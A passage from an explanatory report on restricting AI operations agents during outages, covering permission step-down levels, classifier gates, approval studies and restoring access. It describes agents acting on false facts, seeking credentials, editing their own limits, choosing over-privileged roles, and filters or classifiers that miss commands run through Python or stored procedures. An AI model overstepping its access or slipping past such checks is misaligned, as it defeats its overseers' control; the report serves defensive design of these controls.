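Deferring changes makes some outages longer. In the checkout example, a company that made the restart wait for the engineer would lose an average of $1,060 more than if it let the session act. If this happened 20 times a year, the company would lose about $21,000 more, and its customers would spend more time unable to pay. A rule that defers every change would be simple but expensive for a company with many small outages.

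Deferral can also make a temporary mitigation permanent. A nightly restart can hide a memory leak for months if nobody looks at the ticket for the proper repair. Google's *Incident management guide* recommends agreeing on a target date for each follow-up action and weighing these actions against work on new features. Each mitigation an agent applies should have a ticket for the remaining repair, with its own deadline.

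Tickets only help if people read them. If a company's agents defer 30 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take five hours of engineers' time a day. An overloaded team will ignore the tickets or approve them unread. CSF Tools lists a NIST control under which software highlights proposals that nobody has decided on within a set period. This exposes a backlog, but a team can just as easily ignore a long list of highlighted proposals.

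A company can shorten the list of deferred changes by merging tickets about the same fault and allowing each agent only a few open proposals. It can also simplify review. AWS notes that, according to research, review by teammates can control risk as well as a formal board does, so most deferred changes don't have to wait for a weekly meeting. If engineers keep approving the same narrow, reversible change after properly checking it, the company can make it a standard change with a defined trigger, which agents no longer have to defer.

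## Rules that limit what an agent may change

Once a company has decided which changes can wait, it needs a way to stop an error-prone session from making them. A written policy sets out which permissions the session loses and when. Technical limits enforce the policy, so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Four levels of permission

A company could start from the policy below. Every session begins at the top level. When the harness detects one of the signals, it automatically moves the session to a lower level, which is called a step-down.

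| Level | What the session can do | Signals that move it here | Who hears about it | What restores access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded writing | Read, propose, and make narrow, reversible changes from a prepared list | None (normal starting level) | Nobody | Not needed |
| Proposing only | Read and submit proposals | Two changes for the same fault fail their checks, a query contradicts the belief behind a change, or a summary drops a rule | The on-call engineer | The harness puts back the dropped rule, or a fresh session takes over and passes its checks |
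| Reading only | Run queries and answer questions | Two proposals rest on facts that turn out to be false | The on-call engineer and the service's owner | A fresh session takes over and passes its checks |
| Stopped | Nothing | The agent looks for credentials it wasn't given, tries to edit its own limits or follows an attacker's text, or a person orders a stop | The on-call engineer and the security team | An investigation, then a new session with new credentials |

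Nobody has tested these thresholds, so a company would have to adjust them to its own sessions. A failed query doesn't trigger any restriction, because agents correct many such errors themselves and a query changes nothing. The signals for a step-down suggest that the agent believes something false or has lost an instruction. A session can skip levels. If the agent starts searching for other people's credentials, the harness stops the session immediately.

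Proposing changes and only reading are separate levels because proposals use up engineers' time, and a tired engineer may approve a bad one. A session that can only read is still useful, since the engineer can ask it what it has already tried. The emergency exception applies at both levels, but the harness carries out the prepared fix itself.

### One session, from a mistyped name to a hand-over

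Suppose a shop's search page becomes slow at 10:00, and the harness starts a session to repair it. The search service runs as four stateless copies. At 10:02 the agent asks for the service's status but mistypes its name. The command fails, the agent corrects it, and the session stays at the top level.

The agent then finds a log line that shows one copy using 95% of its memory, so it restarts that copy. The restart is on the prepared list, and the other three copies keep serving customers. The harness measures search times for two minutes and detects no improvement. At 10:09 the agent restarts another copy for the same reason, which doesn't help either.

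Two changes for the same fault have now failed, so the harness restricts the session to proposing changes. It withdraws the session's write credential and notifies the on-call engineer. It adds a message to the session's history explaining how to submit a proposal, so the agent has a permitted way to continue.

The agent proposes doubling every copy's memory and cites the 95% figure. The harness repeats the query and gets 60%, because the 95% figure came from a log line from a backup the night before. The agent then proposes returning to the previous release, claiming that the current one went live at 09:55. The deployment record shows that it went live the previous afternoon. Both proposals relied on false claims, so the session becomes read-only at 10:15.

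The harness now starts a fresh session with the original request word for word, the cloud provider's record of the two restarts, and current measurements. In this session, the agent finds that the search database has run out of connections and proposes closing the idle ones. The engineer checks the connection count and approves the change at 10:21.

The old session made two needless restarts, which did little harm. Without the step-down, it could have gone on to replace a healthy release. But a harness that stepped the session down after the first failed command would have called an engineer about a typing mistake.

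### Withdrawing access during a session

Many credentials keep working until they expire, even if the company has since decided to restrict the agent. If a credential lasts an hour and the harness stops renewing it at a random moment, it has half an hour left on average. An agent that makes one change a minute could make 30 more changes in that time. The credential that AWS issued in Takayama's test covered a single operation, so there would have been almost no access to withdraw.

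The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) recommends similarly narrow permissions. In its example, a customer asks for a new shipping address on account 123, but a typing error in the support ticket leads the agent to account 132. A general permission to edit customer records would allow the agent to change the wrong account, while a permission for one address change on account 123 would block the error and expire after use.

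Snowflake, a widely used cloud database service, can check a session's permissions at every request. By default, an agent working for a user has all of that user's permissions. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a limit that administrators can set on the agent's permissions. The agent can then do only what both the user's permissions and the limit allow. For example, it might be able to read every database but write only to a sandbox.

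The agent can't loosen this ceiling from inside its session. An administrator can change it, and the change applies from the next request, even in open sessions. A monitor with administrator rights could therefore make a running session read-only almost immediately. However, administrators set the ceiling for a whole account or for a user, so the change would affect every agent session it covers. To restrict only one agent, the company would have to give that agent its own user.

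A step-down also has to cover credentials that the harness never issued, like the token in PocketOS's files. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, it blocks requests for the host machine's credentials until an administrator has named the identity that the task should use. This may not protect a token in an ordinary file, so companies should also keep such files out of the agent's reach.

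Deletion protection can block deletions that these limits miss. It helps only if the agent lacks permission to turn it off, and in the DataTalks.Club case the agent had that permission. A delay before deletion takes effect is useful too if, unlike Railway's, it also applies to requests from programs.

### Separate agents for reading and writing

A company can also keep write access away from the model that makes the diagnosis. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, divided an operations agent into four parts:

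- The Observer plans the investigation and chooses the next step, but can't run commands.
- The Probe runs commands that only read.
- The Executor makes changes from a list of permitted commands, and can have the Probe check the system first.
- The Compressor shortens the results for the Observer.

This design makes a step-down simple, because the harness only has to stop calling the Executor. The diagnosis can continue as before.

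Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab and compared it with STRATUS, the system described earlier that reverses failed repairs. "Best of five" means that at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Model and system | All 86 tasks | The 13 repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with STRATUS | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini with AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-14B with STRATUS, best of five | 41.9% | 15.4% |
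| Qwen3-14B with AOI, best of five | 66.3% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain agent | 57.0% | 76.9% |

A company repairing a live system may not get five attempts. On single attempts with Qwen3-14B, AOI still succeeded more often than STRATUS (38.6% versus 22.1%).

Yang and colleagues credit the gains to separating reading from writing. They argue that the Observer can explore freely because it can't break anything, and that the Executor acts only once there is enough evidence. This is plausible, but AOI also adds a new memory system and shortened results, so the comparison can't show how much the separation contributed. Of the 86 tasks, 73 involve only finding or explaining a fault. On the repair tasks, the stronger Claude model did better with a plain agent than either smaller model did with AOI.

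The scores suggest that a company can separate reading from writing without making diagnosis worse. They don't measure how much safer the separation makes repairs, because they count only solved tasks, not damage to healthy services.

### Permission that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent keeps its permissions only while current evidence supports them. Assurance here means justified confidence that the agent can do its job safely.

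The company first sets a ceiling on what the agent can ever do. The system then looks for evidence, such as test results, that is both valid and applicable. Suppose an agent passed its tests on a quiet network. The results stay valid during a major outage, but they may no longer apply, because nobody tested the agent in those conditions. Applicable evidence supports claims such as "this agent can restart services safely". The company's policy turns those claims into permissions, which can never exceed the ceiling:

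current permissions ≤ the company's ceiling

One of Shajari's examples is much like restricting an agent from making changes to only proposing them. A trading agent's model, tools, credentials and market are unchanged, but a monitor detects that text from outside sources increasingly influences its actions, in conflict with its instructions. The system marks the integrity of the agent's context as degraded, and the agent loses the right to execute live trades. It can still analyse securities, make recommendations and propose orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. The system doesn't have to establish whether the model is confused, because the loss of supporting evidence is enough to justify the restriction.

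Shajari describes this example without testing it. The prototype's tests covered other triggers, using a trading program and a simulated broker. When market conditions moved outside those in which the agent had been evaluated, its order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. The original limit and the permission were restored when conditions returned to normal. In another test, a cautious policy and a more tolerant one were applied to the same evidence. The cautious policy ended live trading, while the tolerant one allowed it to continue with a $5,000 limit.

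The tests show that the software follows its rules, but showing that the rules prevent losses would require a comparison with agents working under fixed limits.

The proposal also covers outdated approvals. Suppose an engineer approves a restart, but the session steps down to tighter permissions while the command is still in a queue. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's permissions and attaches the current number to every approval. If the permissions have changed since the approval, the numbers differ and the system rejects the command. In the prototype, the system rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker.

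A small gap remains because permissions can change after the check but before the provider accepts the command. To close it, the provider would have to check the number itself when it makes the change. A later step-down can't cancel a deletion that the provider has already accepted.

### What current products do

Most of the products below let people set permissions in advance, but Claude Code's auto mode is a partial exception. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

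| Product or system | What changes a session's permissions |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Repeated blocked actions, or a person changing the mode |
| Delta Air Lines' switch | Evaluation scores that cross a threshold, which cuts the agent off completely |
| Azure SRE Agent | A mode that the customer sets for each incident plan and scheduled task |
| AWS Ops Agent | The customer's write setting and role, with approval for each change |
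| Snowflake | An administrator or user narrowing the ceiling |

Claude Code's trigger detects attempts at forbidden actions, which are only one sign of an error-prone session. An agent could restart the wrong service ten times without setting it off if each restart looked permissible. The trigger is fairly resistant to random false alarms, though. If the classifier wrongly blocked 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another, it would block all three in a given run of three about eight times in a million. Real false alarms would cluster more than this, because an agent may retry an action that the classifier has just blocked.

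Claude Code also has a plan mode, which comes close to limiting the agent to proposing changes. According to Anthropic, the agent in this mode investigates and writes a plan, and in most sessions the harness blocks its edits until the user approves the plan. The agent can still run shell commands, but either the classifier or the user has to approve any that aren't known to be read-only. A separate list of forbidden actions applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all permission checks.

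Microsoft suggests requiring approval when Azure SRE Agent handles security alerts or production incidents, but not when it runs daily health checks. Only administrators can approve actions. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a repair but can't carry it out until a manager with the administrator role has reviewed it.

Published guidance suggests changing permissions during a session, but gives few details. Shajari reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends short-lived permissions, a fresh check for each action and agent autonomy that is adjusted as conditions change. One of OWASP's examples is a purchasing agent that keeps using an old approval after its spending limit has fallen. A 2026 NIST concept paper treats changing agents' permissions as a problem that still needs standards.

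AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* recommends combining several warning signs into one health score that automatically switches an agent to a reduced service. It also suggests an alarm when an agent's input reaches 80% of its limit. This advice is meant to keep the agent's service running, but a company could use the same score and alarm to reduce the agent's permissions.

A company should also test whether its step-down works. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends injecting faults at least monthly outside production, with written criteria for passing, and holding larger exercises every quarter. To test a step-down, the company could put a false fact in an agent's history on a copy of the system, then check how quickly the credential stopped working, whether the engineer got the message and whether the hand-over was accurate.

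### Approval by habit

An approval gate protects a system only if the reviewer refuses bad requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment to measure how often people catch dangerous ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published most of the numbers below, and the rest are calculated by subtraction.

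| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (about 5%) and about 15% of those it caught, so they mostly caught the same obvious dangers as the classifier.

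People also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The study may understate how well people catch dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had no real systems at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. An on-call engineer who gets three proposals a night may also be more attentive than a developer who has clicked through 50 prompts. But the dangerous commands in the study were obvious, and a plausible repair based on a wrong diagnosis should be harder to catch.

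Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did in each.

These results make Claude Code's fallback look questionable. After repeated blocks, the harness replaces a classifier that caught 89% of dangerous commands with the user, who might catch far fewer. It would be safer to require approval from both the classifier and the user, even though the user may pay more attention after seeing several blocks. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

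People seem to examine whole plans more closely than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but the difference is large enough to favour showing all the commands for a repair together and asking for approval once.

A company can measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic did. It could occasionally insert a proposal it knows is wrong, with the command disabled, and count how often engineers refuse it. The count would also give the company a real error rate for the decision rule described earlier.

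### Reviewers who see only a summary

A careful reviewer can still make the wrong decision if the information comes from the agent. In AAIF's example, the agent's approval request might read "update the customer's shipping address", which is what the customer wanted. Only the account number in the command shows the mistake. The gate should therefore show the exact command and its target, taken from the tool call, next to the customer's original request.

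It should also show fresh query results, like the memory reading that exposed the agent's mistake in the search example.

AI reviewers have the same problem. AOI's Observer decides when to make a change, but it sees only the Compressor's version of the results. Yang and colleagues chose this design to avoid overloading the Observer. But if the Compressor omits the one log line that contradicts the diagnosis, the Observer cannot find it.

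Human review also catches only some faults. Claude estimated that a person's review could have caught the fault in 33% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, and that an independent judge could have caught it in more than twice as many. These estimates are untested.

### Filters that miss unusual commands

A filter that recognises commands by name can miss what they do. According to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have rules that allow any command starting with the name of a programming language, such as Python. A Python program can delete files, call a cloud provider or start other programs, so such a rule permits almost everything. Another 5% allow every shell command. These rules do not apply in Claude Code's auto mode.

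Snowflake's permissions have a similar gap. A stored procedure is a program kept in the database, and some procedures run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's. An agent allowed only to read tables and run procedures could therefore change a table by calling one of these procedures. For this reason, Snowflake offers a stricter setting that excludes stored procedures. Blocking a powerful role may not be enough either, because the agent's main role can inherit the same permissions.

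A filter can reduce this risk by requiring approval for commands it can't interpret. For example, in the mode that lets Claude Code edit files without approval, certain PowerShell commands still need it if an argument contains a quotation mark, because the harness can't determine how PowerShell will interpret the argument. The harness also follows file links, so a link inside the project folder can't lead to an edit outside it.

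The classifier bases its decisions on the circumstances as well as the command. For example, when the agent is about to run a command that discards uncommitted work, the classifier's input shows which files have unsaved changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share fell to 7%. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

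### Limits that stop useful work

A limit that blocks changes when its own check fails can prevent an urgent repair. If the classifier returns no verdict, perhaps because its server has timed out, Claude Code denies the action. That suits coding tasks, which can wait, but a large outage could disrupt both the company's services and its connection to the classifier. The agent would lose its write access when the company most needed repairs. The prepared emergency fixes should therefore run through a separate path that doesn't require the classifier.

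Unattended sessions have a related problem because nobody is there to answer approval requests. When developers run Claude Code from a script without choosing a mode, it denies any call that needs approval unless they have arranged another way to approve it. An overnight job could therefore stop half-finished. The company should decide beforehand whether to alert an engineer when this happens or leave the job until morning.

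A block doesn't have to end a session. Anthropic says the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case at the company, an agent assigned to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the choice, and the work could continue with narrower access. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm.

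### Returning access

In current products, users can easily restore an agent's access, and none of the following steps checks whether the agent is still working from a false assumption. According to an unofficial guide by Arantic, approving a single action after auto mode has paused switches it back on. Approving a plan in Claude Code can put the session into auto mode, which covers later actions as well as the approved plan. In Snowflake's assistant, a user who has restricted a chat can lift the restriction by opening a new one.

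A company can add that test by starting every fresh session at the proposing level and raising its level only after certain checks. Starting fresh removes the old history, but restoring an earlier state would not have been enough in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In ten of the 95 runs, the trouble began when a managing agent handed its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents never saw the user's real question.

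The harness should therefore pass on the user's request and later instructions word for word. Claude judged that comparing the work with a fixed statement of the task could have caught the fault in 64 of the 95 runs, and that recording the source of each stored fact could have caught it in 36. A hand-over note, like the record of a deferred change, should give a source and a time for every fact, and the harness should recheck the facts that the next change depends on.

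The harness should leave out any of the old session's conclusions that the next session doesn't need, because labeling them as unreliable isn't enough. AAIF cites tests by Shub Argha in which a warning about untrusted context cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

The new session may also repeat something the old one did, such as refunding a customer. Programs usually prevent this by giving each operation a unique key, so the server ignores a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request anew each time, so a key based on the request's wording may not match. The harness should instead attach the key to the step in the task and keep its own list of completed steps.

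After these checks, an engineer who didn't work on the original repair should decide whether to restore write access. For low-risk services, an independent model could decide instead. Approving one of the session's proposals wouldn't restore its access, and the agent's assurance that it has found the problem shouldn't count toward the decision.

A probation period can then test whether the false belief has survived. During probation, an independent check approves each change before it runs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the new session has inherited the fault. If it has, 40% of its changes are wrong, and otherwise 3% are. After k correct changes in a row, the odds that it has inherited the fault are:

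(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.60 ÷ 0.97)^k

Three correct changes reduce the probability that a session is error-prone from 30% to about 9%, and five reduce it to about 4%. If each check takes two minutes, a probation of five changes takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time. A single wrong change would raise the probability from 30% to about 85%, so the probation should end after one wrong change and the session should go back to only proposing changes.

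The calculation assumes that the checks recognise wrong changes and that each change tests the same belief. An agent with a false belief about the database could restart five web servers correctly and see nothing that contradicts that belief. The probation should therefore include changes that depend on the facts the old session got wrong. If no such change comes up, the company can restore access for restarts and keep requiring approval for database changes.
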